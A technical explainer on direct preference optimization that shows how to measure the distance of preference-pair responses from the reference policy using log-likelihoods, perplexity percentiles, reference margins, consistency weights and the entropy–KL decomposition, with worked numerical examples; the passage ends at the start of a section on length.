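# Measuring how far preference data lies from the reference policy before direct preference optimization

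## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy, assigns to them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate scoring model, then has the language model write new responses to be scored. DPO skips both steps. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO keeps two models in memory and RLHF keeps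 four. DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 among the late-2025 models with a DPO stage.

DPO generates no text during training, so the preference pairs can come from any source, and many come from other models. The reference policy may assign such text a very low probability. Determining how low, and whether it matters, requires the quantities in the loss.

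### How a model assigns a likelihood to a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, written $\pi$. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, so its log-likelihood is a sum:

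$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-likelihood is −2.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Computing the log-likelihood takes one pass of the model over the prompt and response, with no sampling, so a model can score text that it would almost never generate.

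Before DPO, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good responses to many prompts and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that, in practice, the resulting checkpoint serves as both the starting point for DPO and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

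### From the objective to the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Like RLHF, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and an annotator prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when the reward of $y_w$ is higher by 2.

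The policy that RLHF looks for is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

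$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy often writes things that the reference rarely writes. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets the price of drift.

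This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies the probability, relative to other responses, by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

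DPO gets round $Z(x)$ by turning the equation inside out. Solving for the reward shows that it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is called the implicit reward:

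$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Maximising the likelihood of the observed labels then means minimising the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and which training averages over all the pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward records how much more likely training has made a response, not how likely the response is. With β = 0.1, a response that climbs from −200 to −190 nats earns an implicit reward of 1, and so does one that climbs from −20 to −10.

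Written out, the difference inside σ contains four log-likelihoods, and regrouping them shows where the reference enters:

$$\beta\Big\{\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

The second bracket is the reference margin, which is fixed for each pair. The loss falls as the policy's margin rises above it. Lambert implements the loss this way in four lines of code. He recommends computing the reference's log-likelihoods once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half. The stored log-likelihoods are also the raw data for judging how far the pairs lie from the reference.

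At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so the expression in braces is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, however improbable its text. Each update pushes up the log-likelihood of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a strength of β times $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid factor starts at one half, rises towards one for pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order, and shrinks towards zero for pairs that the policy already separates well. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the log-likelihood of the rejected one falls faster.

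The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference. For example, an implicit reward gap of 2 requires a shift of 2 nats in the policy's margin at β = 1, and 20 nats at β = 0.1. In one set of runs, Rafailov and colleagues tried β values from 0.05 to 5.

### Where the pairs come from

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outlined in 2023, the reference policy generates both responses to every prompt, and people then label them. The algebra above doesn't require the responses to come from the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses one distribution, μ, to generate the two responses and a separate distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to anchor the policy. The 2023 pipeline is the special case in which μ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

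Public datasets seldom fit that case. The best known is UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard, through several sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues wanted varied responses, so they also put a randomly chosen principle in the system prompt for each one. Even if the model being trained is in the pool, it answered fewer than a quarter of the instructions. Nectar, another public dataset, also contains GPT-4's rankings of responses from several models.

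DPO needs pairs, so users of UltraFeedback compare responses by either their overall score or the average of their four aspect scores, and label the higher-scoring response as chosen. This discards the size of the gap between the scores. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, a pair scored 5 against 1 gets the same label as a pair scored 3 against 2.

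Editing is another way to make preference pairs. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, describe several such schemes for models that answer questions about images. In RLHF-V and similar methods, the model writes a response, a human or AI expert corrects its errors, and the corrected version becomes the chosen response. POVID and HALVA instead use a ground-truth answer as the chosen response and one with planted errors as the rejected response. A corrected response is mostly the model's own wording, so the parts to which the model assigns low probability should be the corrections.

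### The original advice on the reference

Rafailov and colleagues saw that people would want to reuse public datasets, and they gave a rule for it. If the fine-tuned model that generated the pairs is available, use it as the reference. If it is not, take another model and first fit it to the chosen responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

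They say the step is meant to reduce the shift between the distribution that produced the data and the reference policy used in its place.

They needed the rule in their own experiments. For summaries of Reddit posts, the human preference data compared summaries from a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which an unidentified large model wrote both responses and people picked the better one. No matching fine-tuned model existed, so they fitted Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to the chosen responses and started DPO from the resulting model.

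The rule fits the reference policy only to the chosen response in each pair. Fitting raises the likelihood of chosen responses directly, but raises that of rejected responses only to the extent that they resemble the chosen ones, so it can change the reference margin as well as the overall distance. It also requires an extra training stage. Later researchers have tested it as a remedy for mismatched data, alongside filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model.

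### Three meanings of "on-policy"

Researchers call data on-policy when it comes from, or at least suits, the model being trained. They disagree on the exact criteria, and papers that seem to contradict each other sometimes define the term differently.

"On-policy" most commonly describes which model generated the data. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses the strict definition from reinforcement learning, under which data is on-policy only if the current policy generated it at the current training step. Samples from the starting checkpoint become off-policy after one update, so by this standard DPO on any fixed dataset is almost entirely off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. This looser definition allows the common practice of generating one large batch before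 DPO begins, which avoids having to run a judge during training. A convenient convention for DPO is similar. An on-policy pair consists of two "own samples", meaning responses that the reference policy generated under stated sampling settings, and an off-policy pair consists of responses from other models or people.

Yang and colleagues instead call a response on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it a probability above a small threshold ε, whoever wrote it. They reason that fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities only slightly, so the starting policy can stand in for the current one. Under this definition, fitting the reference to another model's responses can turn off-policy data into on-policy data, which is impossible under the authorship definition. The weakness of the probability definition is that a response's probability falls as it gets longer. UltraFeedback responses average 305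 tokens, and a response of that length whose tokens each had probability one half would have a total probability of about $10^{-92}$. A fixed threshold low enough to admit a typical long sample would also admit a lot of short nonsense.

A third usage treats on-policy as a matter of degree. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) vary how stale the samples are, either by drawing larger batches before sampling from the updated policy again or by taking more gradient steps on each batch. They also describe how well a preference dataset covers the reference policy by the average density of its responses under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. One can estimate this density for a fixed dataset before DPO starts, unlike staleness, which is a property of the training schedule.

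A policy usually assigns higher probability to its own samples than to responses from other sources. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) includes a check on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, in which the starting policies gave their own samples higher probability than the dataset's responses. Individual responses can be exceptions. GPT-4's one-word answer to a simple factual question may be exactly what a small model would have written, and a small model sampled at high temperature can produce text to which it assigns very low probability.

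### Benchmarks and reward models

Studies of preference data mostly use another model to evaluate the trained model. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer to each instruction is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with the baseline. Such judges are biased towards long answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to get a length-controlled win rate. When the baseline model was prompted for brevity or detail, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

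Arena-Hard (short for Arena-Hard-Auto) has 500 harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. A judge model compares each answer with one from a strong baseline such as GPT-4-0314. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result is again a win rate.

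Researchers often use one of two reward models instead of an annotator to label their own samples. PairRM is the released version of PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced in *LLM-Blender*. It reads the prompt and two candidate responses together and estimates which response is better, so ranking more than two candidates requires combining multiple pairwise comparisons. ArmoRM, by Wang and colleagues, scores one response at a time. A Llama-3 8B model predicts ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness. After a correction removes the ratings' correlation with verbosity, a small gating network weights them according to the prompt.

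Neither PairRM nor ArmoRM is independent of UltraFeedback. LLM-Blender's model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, lists UltraFeedback among the training sets, and ArmoRM's verbosity correction is calibrated on it. The two models also don't always agree with GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback. An experiment that replaces UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own samples and labels them with PairRM or ArmoRM therefore changes both the source of the responses and the judge.

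## Computing the distance from log-likelihoods, and what the numbers mean

A log-likelihood is hard to interpret on its own. A response that scores −240 nats could be an ordinary 300-token answer or a 40-token answer that is very unusual for the reference policy. To tell the two apart, a practitioner samples answers to the same prompts from the reference policy, scores them the same way, and checks where the score of each response in the dataset falls among theirs.

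### Scoring the responses

The first step is to put every prompt into the reference model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The model learned to answer in this format, so omitting it changes the probability of every response. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the TRL training library, the trainer applies the template automatically to conversational datasets. Plain strings need to be formatted by hand.

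The log-likelihoods should also be computed with the prompt that DPO will use. For example, an UltraFeedback response that follows the principle in its system prompt will usually have a lower likelihood without that principle. The same applies to the model's own output. In *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model generated some of its chosen responses from an image plus an enlarged crop, then was trained on them with the original image alone. Those responses are not quite the model's own samples for the input used in training.

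The next step is to compute the log-likelihood of each response under the reference policy. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model that reviews actions in graphical interfaces, describes the convention of summing the log-probabilities of all response tokens, including the first and the end-of-sequence token, but not those of the prompt or padding. The end-of-sequence token is included because the model has to stop there to produce that exact response.

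Training libraries already do most of this computation. TRL has an option, off by default, to compute the reference's log-likelihoods for the whole dataset before training. By default, the August 2026 version also keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, so the stored value for a long response may cover only its opening.

Dividing by the number of tokens actually scored, and flipping the sign, gives the per-token surprisal:

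$$s(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $e^{s}$. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and a model that guesses evenly among all tokens has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. A perplexity of 3.3 corresponds to an even choice among 3.3 tokens at each step. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, so per-token figures from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

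### Placing a response among own samples

No single perplexity threshold separates familiar text from unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues' image answers had mean perplexities of 1.76 (chosen) and 1.79 (rejected) under the model that wrote them, so a threshold taken from open-ended chat is unlikely to suit them. The threshold has to come from the reference policy's own samples on similar prompts.

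Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used this idea to filter preference data for a 7-billion-parameter model. They sorted requests into ten task types, such as brainstorming, summarisation and translation. For each type, they had the model answer a set of requests, computed the perplexity of every answer, and took the 95th percentile as the limit. They did not use the maximum because a few unlikely generations would have set it. They then merged their own preference data, about 200,000 pairs, with the public Nectar dataset, and kept a pair only if both responses fell below the limit for its task type. After they balanced the task types so that none was more than twice as large as another, about 380,000 pairs remained.

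Separate limits for each task make sense because some tasks allow more reasonable next words than others. A translation allows fewer than a brainstorm, so with one pooled limit, unfamiliar translations could pass while ordinary brainstorms failed.

Suppose that, for one task type, the 95th percentile of negative log-likelihood among the reference policy's own samples is 1.2 nats per token, a perplexity of 3.3. The table applies the filter to four invented pairs.

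| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Result | Reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 tokens, −180 nats: 0.90 per token | 150 tokens, −165 nats: 1.10 per token | Passes | −15 |
| B | 300 tokens, −420 nats: 1.40 per token | 120 tokens, −96 nats: 0.80 per token | Fails | −324 |
| C | 100 tokens, −110 nats: 1.10 per token | 250 tokens, −350 nats: 1.40 per token | Fails | +240 |
| D | 400 tokens, −460 nats: 1.15 per token | 40 tokens, −44 nats: 1.10 per token | Passes | −416 |

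Pair B fails because of its chosen response and pair C because of its rejected one. Averaging the two responses before applying the limit would let pair B pass with an average of 1.10, even though its chosen response has a perplexity of 4.1.

The filter also rejects some of the reference's own samples, because the limit is set so that 5% of them lie above it. If a pair consists of two own samples with independent scores, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Without independence, the chance can range from 5%, if the two responses always fail together, to 10%, if they never do. A dataset that loses 8% of its pairs may therefore be no further from the reference than the reference's own output. Running the filter on own-sample pairs for the same prompts gives a baseline rejection rate to compare with the dataset's.

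Passing the filter shows only that a response's average surprisal is no higher than that of most of the model's own samples. Kutalev and Markoff conclude that the model could, in theory, have generated the responses that pass, but many texts have the same average surprisal, including some that the model would never generate.

### Sampling temperature changes the yardstick

The limit also depends on how the own samples were drawn. Most people sample with a temperature $\tau$, which changes the next-token probabilities before each draw. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, each probability $p(v)$ becomes

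$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u}p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

If the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three options, samples at temperature 1 have an average surprisal of 1.03 nats. At temperature 0.5, the sampling probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the average surprisal under the original distribution falls to 0.91. At temperature 0, it is 0.69. A limit based on low-temperature samples is therefore stricter and would reject a good part of what the same model writes at temperature 1.

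DPO's loss uses the reference's unmodified probabilities, so the direct comparison is with samples drawn from the reference at temperature 1. Lower temperatures are useful for checking whether a dataset resembles the samples a practitioner would replace it with. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built new preference data at temperature 0.7, with a cutoff that also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Either choice is defensible as long as the settings are reported with the result.

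The reference policy's own samples and the dataset responses should both be scored at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the distribution an inference engine samples from can differ from the one behind the log-probabilities it returns. Rescoring the policy's own samples with the code that scores the dataset avoids this problem and ensures that both sets get the same template and end-token treatment.

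### The reference margin

The distance describes each response separately, whereas the reference margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$, is the log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A positive margin means the reference already gives the chosen response a higher probability. The margin uses total log-likelihoods because the loss does.

A pair can be far from the reference and still have a margin of zero. This happens, for example, when two 100-token responses each score −600 nats, or −6 nats per token, which makes both extremely unlikely. Conversely, both responses in pair D of the table pass the filter, but their margin is −416 nats because the chosen response has ten times as many tokens. Their log-likelihoods per token differ by only 0.05 nats.

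The size of the margin determines how far the loss has to fall before the policy ranks a pair correctly, in the sense of giving the chosen response the higher probability. The policy reaches that point when its own margin rises above zero, which corresponds to a loss of

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta m_{\text{ref}}}\big)$$

At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair with a margin of −20 starts at the usual 0.69 and has to fall below 0.13 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. For pair D, it would have to fall below about $10^{-18}$, which no ordinary training run will reach. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls this margin the reference model log-ratio and proves that even mild ranking errors in the reference require a very low loss to correct. In a sample of 1,000 training pairs, most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were ones the reference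 had already ranked correctly. These results concern ranking by total probability, which favours short responses, so a policy that still ranked pair D incorrectly could still have learned something from it.

A published margin may be per token even if its definition doesn't say so. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as a difference between log-likelihoods, but the average they report, 0.017, matches a per-token difference, since ln 1.79 − ln 1.76 ≈ 0.017. They kept pairs with margins between −0.174 and 0.208, the central 95% of their data. Applying those cutoffs to differences in total log-likelihood would discard almost every pair.

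Zhang and colleagues' filter also had a perplexity limit of 2.50, which seems to have had very little effect. Margin cutoffs at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles remove 5% of the 5,733 pairs by definition, or 287, which is the number that the whole filter removed. Zhang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-Max, to compare the pairs with human reference answers. It rated 236 of the 287 removed pairs (82%) as faulty, meaning that the chosen response got the lowest possible score or a lower score than the rejected one, compared with about 5% of the pairs that the filter kept. Extreme margins were thus a good sign of bad labels in that dataset. Its labels came from the way the responses were generated, not from a judge, so the result may not carry over to data like UltraFeedback.

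### The consistency weight

A limit for each task type still groups prompts on which the model is confident with those on which it is not. Sampling several responses from the model for every prompt would fix this, but five samples for each UltraFeedback instruction would mean about 320,000 generations. Zhou and colleagues found a correction that needs no samples.

They wanted to give each pair a weight during training that reflected how likely the policy was to write its responses. The probability of a whole response is too small and too variable to use directly, so they began with the geometric average of its token probabilities:

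$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is one divided by its perplexity. On UltraFeedback prompts, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model gave its own samples widely varying values because it was more certain about some answers than others. One of its own samples could get a low weight simply because the prompt allowed many good answers.

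Their solution was to compare each token's probability with the probability that a sampled token would have at the same point. The model picks token $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, and the token it has then picked has probability $\pi(v)$, so the expected value is the sum of the squared probabilities. Dividing by that sum gives the consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

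Zhou and colleagues compute it with the current policy during training. Using the reference policy instead gives a fixed measurement that you can take before DPO begins.

If the next-token probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The first token gets a factor of 1.30, the second 0.37 and the third 0.19. If the model faced this same distribution at every step, a long own sample would contain the three tokens in proportions of 70%, 20% and 10%, and its weight would be

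$$1.30^{0.7}\times 0.37^{0.2}\times 0.19^{0.1}\approx 0.83$$

The aim was for each of the policy's own samples to have a weight of 1, but the geometric average of their weights is usually lower. The logarithm of this average is $-\log\sum_v\pi(v)^2$ minus the entropy of the distribution. This difference is zero if all the tokens that can occur are equally likely, and negative otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing by the probability of the most likely token. The next table gives the average score of a model's own samples under all three formulas, for an uncertain model and a confident one.

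| Next-token probabilities | No adjustment | Divided by the top probability | Divided by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The sum of squares brings the two cases closest together. Zhou and colleagues saw the same order in their Mistral samples, where the sum of squares produced the narrowest spread of weights.

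*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopted the weight as a measure of distance. The paper gives its range as 0 to about 1, with the model's own samples usually above 0.9 and responses from other models below 0.6. The weight can exceed 1 because the sum of squares is an average of the probabilities. It can never be larger than the largest of them, so the most likely token always gets a factor of at least 1. In the first example, a response made entirely of the most likely tokens would score 1.30. Values above 1 indicate text that is more predictable than the model's own samples at temperature 1.

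The weight requires the full next-token distribution at every position. The stored log-likelihoods do not contain it, so computing the weight means running the reference model over the dataset again. The weight is also conditional on the preceding tokens. Once a response from another source has established a style, the reference model can predict the rest in that style, so the later tokens look consistent with the model even though it would not have started that way.

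### Surprisal mixes entropy with divergence

All of these scores measure how predictable a response is to the reference. How far the source of the responses lies from the reference is a different quantity, and a standard identity connects the two. If a source μ writes responses to a prompt, their average surprisal under the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\underbrace{-\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\log\mu(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy of }\mu}+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

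The decomposition follows from writing $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as $-\log\mu+\log(\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and averaging each term over the source's responses. The first term gives the entropy, which measures how varied those responses are. The second gives the divergence, which measures how far the source differs from the reference and is zero when the source is the reference itself.

Responses from a source with little variety can therefore look closer to the reference than the reference's own samples do. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The figures below are in nats per response.

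| Source | Probabilities of the three responses | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Always the first response | 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The first or the third | 0.63, 0, 0.37 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| The reference's order reversed | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

The source that always gives the first response has an average surprisal of 0.69, against 1.03 for the reference's own samples, but it has the largest divergence in the table. The reversed source has the highest surprisal but the smallest divergence of the three outside sources. The source that alternates between the first and third responses has the same average surprisal as the reference's own samples, although it never produces the second response, which the reference would produce 30% of the time.

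Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this identity to explain why an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. House numbers are simpler images, so their lower entropy could outweigh their greater divergence, even for a perfect model of CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had not measured the two terms separately, and they noted that poor model fit may also contribute.

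Text from modern assistants can show a similar pattern. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of human-written personal narratives under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, before and after newer models rewrote them. The originals averaged 22.8, while the rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet, and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewrites were easier for GPT-2 to predict, even though it learned from human writing and wrote none of these texts. Lower entropy is a plausible reason, but perplexity alone cannot confirm it. GPT-4's responses in a preference dataset could likewise have low perplexity under a small reference model that did not write them.

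The consistency weight doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for the variety of the reference's responses but not the source's. In the three-response example, the sum of squares is 0.38, so the source that always gives the first response scores 0.5 / 0.38, or 1.32, while the reference's own samples average 0.94.

Measuring the divergence also requires the source's probabilities. With these, one can estimate it by sampling responses from the source and averaging $\log\mu(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) lowers the variance of this estimate without changing its expected value. At each position in a sampled response, its method computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions by summing over the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the sampled token. The method works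 when the source is an open model that shares the reference's vocabulary, such as a larger model from the same family. It can't be used for the GPT-4 and Bard responses in UltraFeedback, because those models' next-token distributions are not public.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to another way to remove the source's entropy, which is to score the same responses with a second model and subtract. The entropy appears in both averages and cancels, leaving the source's divergence from the second model minus its divergence from the reference. For preference data, a natural second model would be the pretrained model from which the reference was fine-tuned. The difference would then show whether fine-tuning had moved the reference towards the responses or away from them, which is useful but still isn't the distance. It could also mislead when comparing sources, if one lies much further from the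 pretrained model than another.

### Text that scores too well

Text with unusually low perplexity can also be atypical of the model, so a filter that rejects only high perplexity will miss it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) showed why in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the most likely point is the centre, but almost every sample lies in a thin shell away from it, because the shell has far more volume than the region near the centre. They call the region where samples fall the typical set. One image model gave its highest likelihood to an all-black picture but was never seen to generate one.

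*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) gives a version for text. For example, suppose a model with two tokens repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches otherwise. A long sample from it switches about once every ten tokens and has a surprisal close to 0.33 nats per token. A string that never switches scores 0.11 and is the most likely string of its length, but the chance of 200 tokens without a switch is less than one in a billion. A string that switches every time scores 2.30. An upper limit on surprisal would catch only the string that always switches. The same paper proves that the surprisal of a model's own long samples concentrates around the model's average entropy, so a long response well below that average is as unusual as one well above it.

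Repetition is the most common real case of bad text with low perplexity. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), repeating the last token of a sentence once significantly lowered perplexity, and further repetition lowered it again. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) fed GPT-2 passages of 10 to 570 words, each repeated up to 15 times. After a few repetitions, GPT-2 predicted the passage almost perfectly. An upper limit on perplexity therefore won't filter out a response stuck in a loop, however bad the response is.

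The reference policy may also produce loops itself, though. Kutalev and Markoff collected requests that tended to trigger loops, and their 7B model repeated itself in 11.7% of its answers. Loops in the policy's own samples lower the average surprisal and stretch the lower tail of the distribution, so it is worth searching both the samples and the dataset for repeated strings before setting any limit.

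Memorised text causes the same problem with no visible sign. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes that the perplexity of text from a model's training data can approach 1 if the model is powerful enough to memorise long sequences. Preference data often overlaps with fine-tuning data, and the overlap is deliberate when practitioners follow the advice to fit the reference to the chosen responses first. A low surprisal may then mean that the model has seen those exact strings, not that it would write similar answers to new prompts. Keeping some pairs out of fine-tuning and comparing their scores with the rest would show how much of the apparent closeness comes from memorisation.

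Low scores can also be legitimate, as with a one-word answer to a simple factual question, so it is better to inspect responses in the lower tail than to remove them automatically.

Nalisnick and colleagues' own test takes the absolute difference between a batch's average surprisal and the model's typical average, so it detects averages that are unusually high or low. To set the threshold, one repeatedly draws batches of the same size from data known to fit the model and records how much their averages vary by chance. Testing batches is much more sensitive than testing single responses. If the model's own samples average 0.90 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.18, about 5% of them exceed 1.2, as in the earlier example. The average of 400 such samples has a standard error of 0.009, so a dataset that averages 0.95 over 400 responses differs clearly from the reference, even though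 nearly all of its responses would pass the 1.2 cutoff individually.

Their results for image models complicate the choice of baseline, because the test detected foreign data markedly better when the typical average came from the training set than when it came from the model's own samples. They also set the threshold with held-out data to allow for overfitting. The nearest equivalent to that data in DPO would be a set of fine-tuning responses that the reference never trained on. None of these studies compares the two baselines on preference data. No baseline removes the blind spot that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identified. A source whose entropy and divergence happen to add up to the usual total, like the one that gives only the first or third response, still passes a two-sided test.

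### Length

Total log-likelihood falls with every additional token, so without a correction it mostly ranks responses by length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes how this distorts scores meant to measure a model's uncertainty. Dividing by length removes the main effect, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that it can introduce its own bias.

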